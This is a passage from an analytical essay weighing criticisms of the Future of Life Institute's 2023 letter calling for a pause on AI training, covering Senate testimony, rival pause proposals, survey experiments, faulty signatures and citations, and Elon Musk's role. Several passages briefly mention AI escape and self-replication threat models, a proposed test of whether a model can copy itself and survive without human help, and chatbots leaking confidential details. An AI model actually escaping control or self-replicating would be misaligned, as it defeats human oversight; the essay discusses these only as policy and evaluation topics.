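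The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why FLI had chosen six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz thought six months was a reasonable guess, because six weeks would achieve nothing and nobody would agree to six years. He found the question about resuming much harder to answer on FLI's behalf. Brookings expected a fight over the same question as the deadline approached. Some people would demand an extension, others an end to the pause, and others new rules, while companies would not know whom to hire or what to build.

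Defenders of the letter therefore have to choose between two versions of the pause. If it was to last six months, Mowshowitz was right that it would barely slow progress, but the labs could not have met FLI's safety standard in that time. If it was to last until they met the standard, the objections about China, enforcement and cost all become more serious. FLI benefited from having a modest number in the headline and a much larger demand in the text, but a company considering whether to sign would naturally have worried about the larger demand.

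### What senators and witnesses said in May

Mowshowitz told critics who thought the pause was bad politics that "It's not a political proposal," and said that nobody was suggesting governments should enforce the first step. He overlooked FLI's fallback, a government moratorium, although he had quoted the letter in full.

American officials would have had trouble imposing a six-month pause. According to Brookings, no federal or state body had clear legal authority to stop companies from training large models. The Federal Trade Commission exists partly to protect competition, but a moratorium would have required competitors to stop and restart together. Congress could have passed a law, but companies would have immediately challenged it in court, perhaps arguing that the First Amendment protects their right to train models on lawfully obtained data. Congress also moves slowly. At the hearing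 on 16 May, Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that the Senate's founders had designed it to "slow things down". The committee had just approved bills on the abuse of children online, an issue that had gone almost two decades without attention.

The hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) took place eight weeks after the date on the letter. The witnesses were Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Near the end, the Republican Josh Hawley read out a list of dangers, from lost jobs to manipulated elections. He then said that about a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development", and asked the witnesses whether they agreed.

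Marcus, the only signatory among them, corrected him, saying that the 27,000 or so people who had signed wanted to stop only systems like GPT-5. But when Hawley asked whether he endorsed the moratorium, Marcus said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted instead to stop the release of AI systems to 100 million people or so without outside review, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI needed to pause work on its next model.

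Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. He thought "the frame of the letter is wrong" and that the important things were audits, attempts by testers to make a model misbehave, and safety standards that a model had to pass before training. He did not know what the labs would do after a six-month pause, and asked, "Do we pause for another six?" He rejected a "calendar-clock pause" but expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and would then "need to take a pause", though he said it had seen nothing like that yet.

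Montgomery wanted companies to use the time to put ethics and responsible technology first, without pausing development. She had already said in her opening statement that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation" (rush transcript, Hendrix 2023). When Hawley asked her whether a pause would help people develop safety standards, she replied that she was not sure how practical a pause was. Hawley took up the word "practical" and moved on to an idea he preferred, letting people sue AI companies for harm.

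The Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, then said of a moratorium, "The world won't wait." America's adversaries were moving ahead, he said, and he would be "very, very worried" about an outright halt. Marcus replied, "without militating for any sort of pause", that research was different from release on a massive scale. Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and added that no institution had the power to force anyone to. Marcus agreed that a pause was not realistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to how serious the problems were and to shift effort towards trustworthy AI.

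Two of the three senators who discussed a moratorium rejected it, and the third dropped it after a few minutes. The one witness who had signed the letter would not defend its main demand. This is good evidence that the Senate was not about to impose a moratorium, but it does not show that the letter had put the senators off regulation. The same people spoke favourably of licences, independent testing and liability, and FLI's letter had also asked for auditing, liability and a new regulator. Altman proposed that the government license and test the most capable models. The senators treated the pause as one of several ideas, and did not let their rejection of it count against the others.

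### The case against any pause

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the pause itself in a public conversation on 7 April, advertised as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun compares the letter to a "new wave of obscurantism", citing the Ottoman Empire, which suppressed the printing press and became, in his view, an intellectual backwater. He argues that governments should regulate the products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, and leave research alone. He thinks current language models have only a superficial grasp of reality. He also considers it too early to make human-level AI safe when nobody knows how to build it, and compares the attempt to designing seat belts before the car exists.

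Ng thought AI was already creating great value in areas such as education and health care, and that models better than GPT-4 would create more. He called the pause impossible to implement in a competitive industry, and said the only thing worse would be for governments to impose it. He also rejected the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference. The biologists there were handling organisms that could escape and infect people, whereas he thought an AI escape was implausible for decades or longer. He could not see what a six-month pause would achieve if human-level AI was perhaps 50 years away.

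LeCun's distinction between research and products doesn't fit the letter's target very well. Later in the same conversation he called GPT-4 product development by a company that no longer published how its models worked. By his own rule, governments might have reason to regulate it, though he wanted them to step in when a product endangers the public, not when a company trains a model. Ng's argument about lost benefits applies only to models that did not exist yet, since the letter left people free to use GPT-4 in schools and hospitals.

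Most of their case rests on the belief that dangerous AI was far off. FLI did not share that belief, so their case is an argument against FLI's policy and shows little about whether FLI pursued it well. But Ng also said he would support more research on AI safety, more transparency, auditing, and public money for basic research, all of which resemble items on FLI's own list. FLI could have won the support of one of its most prominent opponents for part of the letter if it had not put the pause first.

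### The defence that the pause was practice

Mowshowitz put the pause first because he valued it "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the groundwork it would lay. He thought that companies that expect their rivals to cheat will not slow down, and that the best way to change that expectation is to do something together and see it work. If people wait to try coordinating until it is urgent, he thought, they will be too late. He compared the pause to the tests that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had run on GPT-4 to see whether it might be an existential threat. Those tests came too early to matter much and were too weak to catch a really dangerous model, but he thought they were worthwhile as practice for better ones.

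This is a good argument for pausing but an incomplete defence of asking for a pause, because the labs learn to trust each other only if they actually stop. When they all ignore a public request, they and everyone else learn that the labs will carry on. Mowshowitz saw little chance that they would agree. But he was also glad that people who wanted AI to slow down were finally saying so, after years of keeping quiet to avoid offending anyone, and that reason holds even though the labs refused.

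### Better-designed pauses

In September 2023, as the six months ended, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised an online debate about pausing AI. Most participants thought the technology was dangerous. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular in that community, sorted their views into five groups in his summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023).

- A *simple pause* asks companies to stop for six months or some longer fixed time, as FLI did.
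- A *surgical pause* comes just before AI becomes dangerous, and lasts only as long as the leaders can afford to wait.
- A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have an agency that can approve or reject new models.
- A *total stop* has no planned end, because its supporters expect dangerous AI to fool any regulator.
- *No pause* was the position of Nora Belrose, who expected a halt to backfire.

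According to Alexander, the organisers of a debate held six months after the letter could not find anyone to argue for the simple pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. He called the pause a "watered-down compromise" that people signed to show support for one of the stronger or cleverer ideas. He exaggerates when he says that nobody really supported it, since a few signatories interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec did. Still, it is striking that the pause had no advocate among so many sympathisers.

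Alexander's first reason is that most people thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. A pause would also create a *compute overhang*, because chips would keep improving while training stopped, and companies could then jump ahead in one step when the pause ended. He argues that gradual progress is safer because engineers can find the faults in each model before building a stronger one. The companies that care most about safety would also be the most likely to obey a pause, which would give the others time to catch up. He sees one benefit, more time to learn how to control AI and prepare society for it, but he thinks other kinds of pause would use that time better. In March, Mowshowitz had thought the overhang would be a real danger after a long pause, but not after six months.

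A surgical pause is meant to get more safety from the same amount of delay. Researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so a pause is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous. In Alexander's example, if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for 1.9999 years to do safety research and still finish just ahead. He acknowledges that nobody may know when the danger is close or how large the lead is. Even so, by this reasoning the six months starting in March 2023 were almost certainly the wrong time to pause.

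A conditional pause sets the timing by naming a trigger in advance. An anonymous participant who worked at a major AI lab gave the example of testing whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. If the model could do 80% of the test tasks 80% of the time, the company would have to stop improving it until the company could show that the danger would not arise. The researcher expected far more people to support such a rule, because few would defend building a system that had just failed a test for serious danger, and because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

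Others in the discussion doubted that the world could stop so easily. A lab's tests might miss the ability that mattered, and even if a warning were clear, persuading thousands of employees, several governments and the public might take years. They therefore thought it better to start working toward an agreement before any warning came. This is close to Mowshowitz's case for practice, and it is the best argument against simply replacing FLI's request with a conditional one.

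The anonymous researcher also opposed building public pressure for a pause, arguing that it would make companies work on looking safe rather than being safe. The researcher thought this was already happening a little, as labs chose their public words partly with worried outsiders in mind. At worst, the researcher argued, a lab might replace its safety team with compliance and public relations staff, because the most useful research is technical and hard to explain. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, disagreed. She argued that most people in Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it, and that the movement was wasting this support by dealing only with companies and officials.

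The researcher could see how a lab makes decisions, but also had an obvious reason to prefer that the public leave labs alone. The prediction is plausible, but one person's impression is weak evidence for it, and the researcher conceded that pressure has a "huge advantage" in that more gets done. The effect of pressure may also depend on what the public demands, because a company would find it harder to fake a halt to training that outsiders can check than to satisfy a vague wish for responsible AI with a press release.

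### Asking for something you do not expect to get

FLI could have asked for a conditional pause in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, so FLI could have proposed that a test result trigger the pause, though no good test existed yet. In May, Altman told senators, without being asked, that he expected OpenAI would one day have to stop because of something it had found. Putting that in writing would have committed him to little, since OpenAI would still have decided when to stop. But FLI could have pressed him on the details, such as which tests OpenAI would use, who would run them and what result would require it to stop.

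If Tegmark really never expected an immediate pause, critics can't call FLI naive for misjudging the labs, and the labs' refusal to pause doesn't by itself make the letter an error. A refusal can be useful if it shows the public who is refusing and why.

Someone who expects a refusal should write the request so that refusing is awkward, but FLI made it easy. Its letter set no threshold, so nobody could say exactly what a lab was refusing to do. It misstated what OpenAI was training, which let Altman respond by correcting the mistake. It also asked for a standard of safety that some of FLI's own allies thought impossible, which gave cautious people a respectable reason not to sign. FLI had what it needed to write a letter that gave a figure for computation, named the companies and asked each of them what would make it stop. That letter would have been harder to dismiss, though no more likely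 to produce a pause in 2023.

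## The charge that the letter was easy to caricature

Altman could dismiss the letter by correcting a mistake in it, while others made fun of it. Critics called it a "hot mess" of hype, according to The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023), and on 30 March a room of White House reporters laughed at a warning that one of them had raised along with the letter.

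FLI was responsible for only part of the ridicule. It chose the letter's wording, the research cited and the way signatures were collected, but not what MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME on the day the letter made headlines. The ridicule is evidence of a strategic error only where FLI could have foreseen it and had a better way to write or publish the letter.

### Propaganda, jobs and the end of civilisation

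FLI's letter asked four consecutive questions in the same form, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation. It offered one immediate remedy for all of them. Mowshowitz separated the worry that AI will pollute what people read and take away their work from the worry that it will take control of the future and perhaps kill everyone. He thought both were serious but needed "very different approaches". Watermarks may help a reader spot a fake photograph, but they don't restrain a system that its makers can't control. A limit on training might prevent such a system, but people could still use GPT-4 to write propaganda.

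He also connected this mixture of concerns to the part of the letter that worried him most, the burden of proof, because developers would have to meet it on jobs as well as on human survival.

People who worried mainly about present harms disliked the same list for the opposite reason. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, the effect on workers and safety were among AI's main risks, but thought FLI had chosen a speculative version of each.

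Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the main difficulty in spreading propaganda is getting people to see it, since false text is easy to produce. They worried more that people would trust fluent answers that were wrong. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they thought AI would shift power from workers to a few companies long before it made everyone redundant. Companies had already trained image generators on artists' work without paying the artists, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. In response to FLI's warning about losing control of civilisation, they pointed to ordinary security holes. Users had extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market, and a hacked AI assistant could expose its owner's personal data or spread a computer worm.

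Kapoor and Narayanan also accused FLI of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates how powerful a product is and so helps to advertise it. FLI had cited OpenAI's own paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", although exams written for people are a poor measure of how useful a model is in practice. They thought fear of misuse would also give companies an excuse for secrecy, an excuse OpenAI had already used for disclosing so little about GPT-4. They wanted governments to treat AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for different uses, such as search engines and medical tools.

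They were right that a pause on training would not help the artists or the workers. FLI partly shared their complaint about power, since it had also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Narayanan's position was milder than some of his language. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports him calling the letter's questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous", but also quotes a tweet in which he called them "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms.

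Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper FLI had cited, published a joint statement on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and they objected to the talk of "powerful digital minds". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary from the DAIR Institute, the research institute Gebru founded, says the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations". The four therefore wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

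They also distrusted FLI itself. Axbom (2023) quotes them as unsurprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization". Longtermists believe the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and their critics think this makes it easy to neglect people suffering today.

In its FAQ the same day, the Future of Life Institute answered that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". It listed discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, harm to workers and environmental damage, and said it had supported the EU's AI law and other measures against them. Bender had named almost the same harms in her tweets about the letter. But FLI had left discrimination, the environment and the treatment of data workers out of the letter itself. One more sentence covering them would not have won over Gebru and her colleagues, who disagreed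 with FLI's whole outlook, but it would have made the charge of indifference harder to believe.

### The case for mixing the two

Mowshowitz was "very confident" that FLI had mixed the two worries on purpose. He thought a pause in training was the only readily available step that would help prepare for dealing with either of them. He was guessing at FLI's motives, but his guess fits the FAQ, where FLI wrote that everyone concerned about AI should be able to contribute.

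The signatories did have different worries. The FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn endorsed the letter because of existential risk, and Tegmark played down the question about jobs. Bengio gave more political reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He feared that people could use machines that now pass for human in conversation against democracy, and that powerful tools would concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. Gary Marcus told Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, that there were "serious near-term and far-term risks". Most of the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, so FLI would probably have lost some of them if it had written only about extinction.

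The mixture did not attract the best-known researchers on present harms, but it may not have hurt FLI much either. Mowshowitz disliked it and supported the letter anyway, and Gebru and Bender would hardly have preferred a letter about extinction alone. Some people on each side could still work together on another text. Later in 2023, VentureBeat reported that Gebru had signed a statement against AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind. FLI might have found more common ground if it had consulted such critics during drafting, as it consulted Bengio and Russell.

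### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Many critics said the letter did harm by drawing attention away from real problems. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said FLI's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". This could mean that ordinary people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation, or that officials and funders spend less time and money on those problems.

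In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about ordinary people. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

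Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, participants who read such warnings should rate those harms lower than participants who read nothing. The table shows the difference in points on each rating scale. The last column gives the p-value, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if the p-value is below 0.05.

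| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
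| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one of the seven results for immediate harms suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect may have been real, but in the third and largest study the difference was small and in the other direction. Participants also consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

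This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint. It can't settle Myers West's version, because participants rated each danger separately and could be very worried about all of them, while a Senate committee with time for one hearing has to choose. The participants also read a few headlines once, a year after the letter, whereas officials in 2023 heard about the subject for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise finds that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

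Officials gave existential risk more of their time in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, notes that the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. But critics would have to show that this left less time for present harms, and some evidence suggests it did not. In May, senators who had heard about the pause went on to discuss licences, testing and liability. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, so at least some legislators shared the critics' concern. The letter may still have drawn some official attention away from present harms, but nobody has shown that it did.

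### Names that nobody had checked

FLI's trouble with signatures was separate from its opinions. Vice reports that the first list included signatures by people impersonating Altman, LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Perrigo saw Altman's name appear and then disappear, and TIME could not verify that all the signatures were genuine.

Xi's name was an obvious prank, but the other two could mislead people. If the head of OpenAI had really agreed to pause, that would have been the most important news about the letter. LeCun was a prominent opponent of the pause, and a week later he compared the letter to the suppression of the printing press. By listing him as a supporter, FLI gave him a legitimate complaint before he had made any argument.

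FLI made this worse by overstating its checks. It told Vice that it had "independently verified" all signatories by contacting them directly. Two days after the letter made headlines, FLI promised in its FAQ only that the names at the top of the list were genuine, and blamed the false ones on the broken embargo and on people who had "maliciously" added names. It removed the false names, stopped displaying new signatures until it had checked each one, and put a notice on the page inviting anyone listed by mistake to get in touch.

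Of the embarrassments that followed publication, the fake signatures were the easiest to foresee and prevent. The leak and the malicious strangers were bad luck, but an organiser with FLI's experience of open letters should expect such things. Even after the leak, FLI could have accepted signatures and kept them hidden until staff had checked them, which would have delayed the famous names by a day or two.

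But the harm seems to have been brief. Vice put the false names near the top of its story, while Perrigo gave them two sentences. On 30 March the White House press secretary discussed the letter without questioning who had signed it, and in May Senator Hawley was still citing it as the view of about a thousand technology leaders.

### Citing people who disagreed

FLI opened the letter with the "profound risks" of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". It wrote that extensive research had shown these risks, and listed twelve works in a footnote. Within days, four of the cited researchers objected, Reuters reported on 31 March in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

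Three of them had worked on "Stochastic Parrots", the first work in the footnote. Bender wrote on Twitter that the risks they had described were about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the environment and to the supply of reliable information, and never about "too powerful AI". Mitchell told Reuters that FLI had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru thought it odd to demand a pause on stronger models while ignoring the many problems with GPT-4.

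The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut. Her paper was about existential risk, so she might have seemed a safer choice, but she and her co-author had argued that AI already in use could affect how people make decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other such threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

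Tegmark replied, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." His point that a citation does not imply support for the whole letter is fair. But the sentence citing the two papers is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and both papers were about the dangers of systems without it. Bender and Dori-Hacohen were objecting to the claim that Tegmark said they endorsed.

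Other cited researchers were content with the letter. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, stood by it and told Reuters that it made sense to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. Still, the objections gave newspapers a simple story in which experts disowned a campaign that relied on their work. FLI could have foreseen this by comparing the papers with the sentence that cited them, or by emailing their authors. It could also have dropped the two papers and kept the other ten works, or cited the two separately for the claim that present AI already does harm. That citation would have been accurate and would have helped FLI answer Kapoor and Narayanan.

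### Yudkowsky's article and the White House briefing

Yudkowsky began his TIME article with FLI's letter, which he rejected as too weak. He wrote that if someone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that six months would not help because making such a system safe might take decades. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power over time.

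He also wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should put preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

By 30 March, Yudkowsky was defending himself against accusations of calling for violence. He answered that every law and treaty rests on force in the end, and that he had been honest about the consequences. The next day he added that he had not proposed nuclear strikes, but wanted governments to go ahead with a conventional attack even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation. The distinction is real, but few people who had heard only a summary of the article would have known about it.

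On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both texts at the White House briefing, one after the other, and got two very different reactions (The White House, 2023). He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, answered soberly that the letter raised challenges the administration had addressed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and that a "comprehensive process" on AI was under way.

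Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and remarked on Doocy's delivery. When he asked whether the warning was as crazy as it sounded, she went back to the letter, as though Yudkowsky had signed it, which he had not: "We understand what their concerns are."

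Reporters also put the letter and Yudkowsky's views together, some more carefully than others. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* covered both in one story but explained that Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger and wanted to go further. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* introduced the exchange by describing the call for a pause, then moved to Doocy's questions about a "looming robot apocalypse". Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported it under a headline about Jean-Pierre's laughter rather than her sober answer about the letter.

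It was somewhat fair to connect the letter with Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, signed the letter as a step in the right direction but said that he agreed more with Yudkowsky. FLI could have expected people with stronger views to comment, but it could hardly have predicted that TIME would publish a case for airstrikes on the day the letter made the news, and it couldn't have prevented this. This part of the ridicule was mostly bad luck. Whether a more extreme voice also helped FLI by making its request look moderate is a separate question.

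Jean-Pierre's first answer may have harmed FLI more than her laughter did. Because FLI had mixed present and future dangers, she could reply to a letter about losing control of civilisation by citing a document that covered algorithmic discrimination and data privacy. This is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's complaint. FLI's milder questions made the letter easier to take seriously, but they also let officials answer those and ignore the rest. The laughter did not put off every politician. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, told Fox News that he planned a series of hearings on AI.

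### The "doomer" label

Opponents of AI regulation often call people who fear extinction from AI "doomers". If the letter gave rise to this label, it did lasting damage to FLI's cause, but dated examples of similar mockery suggest that the label's history is more complicated.

The letter drew such language within days, when the trade magazine Computing published *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised a letter from people who were more optimistic about AI. Fortune (2023) quotes BCS calling the pause unrealistic and describing the earlier letter, clearly FLI's, as "signed by Elon Musk". BCS's chief executive added that AI would not "grow up like The Terminator".

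Other attacks from that summer had different targets. In June, a Nature editorial asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, a Washington Post article described how elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse" and traced the idea to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". *Big bang, low bar* quotes both at some length, and the quoted passages mention neither FLI's letter nor Yudkowsky's article. Before either piece appeared, CAIS had published its extinction statement, which gave critics a more recent target.

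None of these examples uses the word "doomer", and a handful of articles can't show how a word spread. But people who study AI risk had a similar term, "p(doom)", for the probability that AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi connect the term to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put that probability at 5%. The letter probably made the mockery more frequent by making the subject famous, but opponents didn't need FLI for the vocabulary.

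Science fiction had already taught people to think of killer robots, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, so critics did not need the letter to supply the images. FLI could certainly have foreseen jokes about the Terminator, but any public warning about losing control of AI would have attracted them, even without a request for a pause. To avoid them, FLI would have had to leave out the danger that worried it most.

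## The charge that Elon Musk's signature discredited the letter

FLI might have been able to keep Elon Musk out of the coverage. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and later criticized it publicly. In March 2023 he signed a letter asking every company to stop at the level OpenAI had just reached. Critics say his signature made it easy for opponents, and for people who simply disliked him, to attribute the request to his motives and avoid discussing whether the risks were real.

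Musk's signature made the letter a strategic error only if people connected the letter with him, suspected him of a selfish reason for signing, and took the request less seriously as a result. The harm must also have outweighed any benefit from his fame, and FLI must have had grounds to expect it. There is plenty of evidence that people connected the letter with Musk and suspected his motives, but surprisingly little that anyone changed their mind because of it.

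### The headlines

Eight of eleven headlines from the first coverage name Musk, always before anyone else. The remaining signatories are just "others" in Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* and Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023). Capelouto's *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (2023) and the headline on Perrigo's article in TIME name only him. Kahn's headline in Fortune adds Steve Wozniak, while Kelly's for CNN, *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (2023), leaves the rest unnamed. Only The Verge's headline, which Joe.My.God. (2023) quotes, mentions AI researchers alongside him.

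The three exceptions are Wired, which wrote of "tech doyens"; Hendrix, who wrote of researchers and executives; and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Experts urge pause on training powerful AI systems* (2023), though its first sentence began with Musk's name. These eleven are not a random sample, but the pattern is strong. None of the headlines mentions Bengio or Russell, who knew far more about AI than Musk did.

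Some reporters also tied FLI to Musk. Kelly called it "a nonprofit backed by Musk". Reuters described the letter as a "Musk-backed campaign" on 31 March, and at first named the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor. It later corrected this to "a major donor".

### Musk's money

Musk did pay for much of FLI's early work. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reports that he decided in January 2015 to give FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Tax filings collected by ProPublica show that FLI received at most $3.3 million in contributions in any year before 2021, so the money must have come in stages or partly by another route. FLI received $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020, and if that includes all of Musk's $10 million, he supplied nearly three-quarters of it. Other donors gave much less. The EA Forum's entry on FLI lists $1.9 million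 from the foundation Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The proportions changed in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million. FLI's contributions that year came to $670.5 million. The Musk Foundation gave $4 million, or 0.6% of the total, according to Fortune's (2022) report on the foundation's tax filing. But it supplied most of the roughly $4.7 million that did not come from Buterin. Reuters' corrected wording was therefore fair. In 2022, the last full year before the letter, FLI reported only $21,898 in contributions from all donors, so Musk can have given it almost nothing that year.

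By March 2023, then, FLI did not depend on Musk's money, although he had done a good deal to help it start. He had also advised FLI, but Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. FLI has since distanced itself further from Musk. On its *Finances* page, it used to state only that it took no money from large technology companies or companies building artificial general intelligence. It now names "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" among the companies whose money it refuses. Nearly all of FLI's donations in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, according to an entry in Germany's register of lobbyists (German Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

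### The company Musk had not announced

People suspected Musk's motives before they had much evidence. By 31 March, Tegmark had heard them say, "Elon Musk is trying to slow down the competition." He told Reuters that he found this "quite hilarious" and that the letter was "not about one company".

Two weeks later, The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) confirmed from a Nevada filing, which the Wall Street Journal had found first, that Musk had incorporated an AI company on 9 March. He was its director, and the head of his family office was its secretary.

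| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI in Nevada without announcing it |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | Most of the press takes up the letter |
| Early to mid-April | Business Insider reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 processors |
| 14 April | Reporters reveal the incorporation of X.AI |
| 12 July | Musk publicly launches the company as xAI |

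Accounts differ on whether Musk signed the letter before or after he founded X.AI. OpenAI later wrote that he backed the pause days after founding the company, while The Verge's reporter at the 2026 trial wrote that he signed shortly before. OpenAI is right. FLI cited an interview from 16 March in the letter, so Musk can't have signed the final text until at least a week after X.AI was incorporated. He might have agreed to an earlier draft. Either way, X.AI existed when the letter came out, and he had not told the public about it.

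The date of the purchase is less clear. Silicon Republic repeats Business Insider's report that Musk bought the processors recently for one of Twitter's data centres. It also repeats a Financial Times report that he was hiring AI researchers and talking to investors in SpaceX and Tesla. Ten thousand was a large number of processors, since training a model like GPT-4 took thousands. When an interviewer asked Musk about the purchase, he did not mention a company, replying that "everyone and their dog is buying GPUs at this point," as The Verge reported.

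### Whether Musk stood to gain

Musk feared AI for years before he had an AI company of his own to protect. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) traces his warnings to that remark, which he made at MIT in 2014. In 2017 he told a meeting of American governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation. Those speeches and the 2015 donation are hard to reconcile with the claim that he invented the fear in March 2023 to slow down OpenAI.

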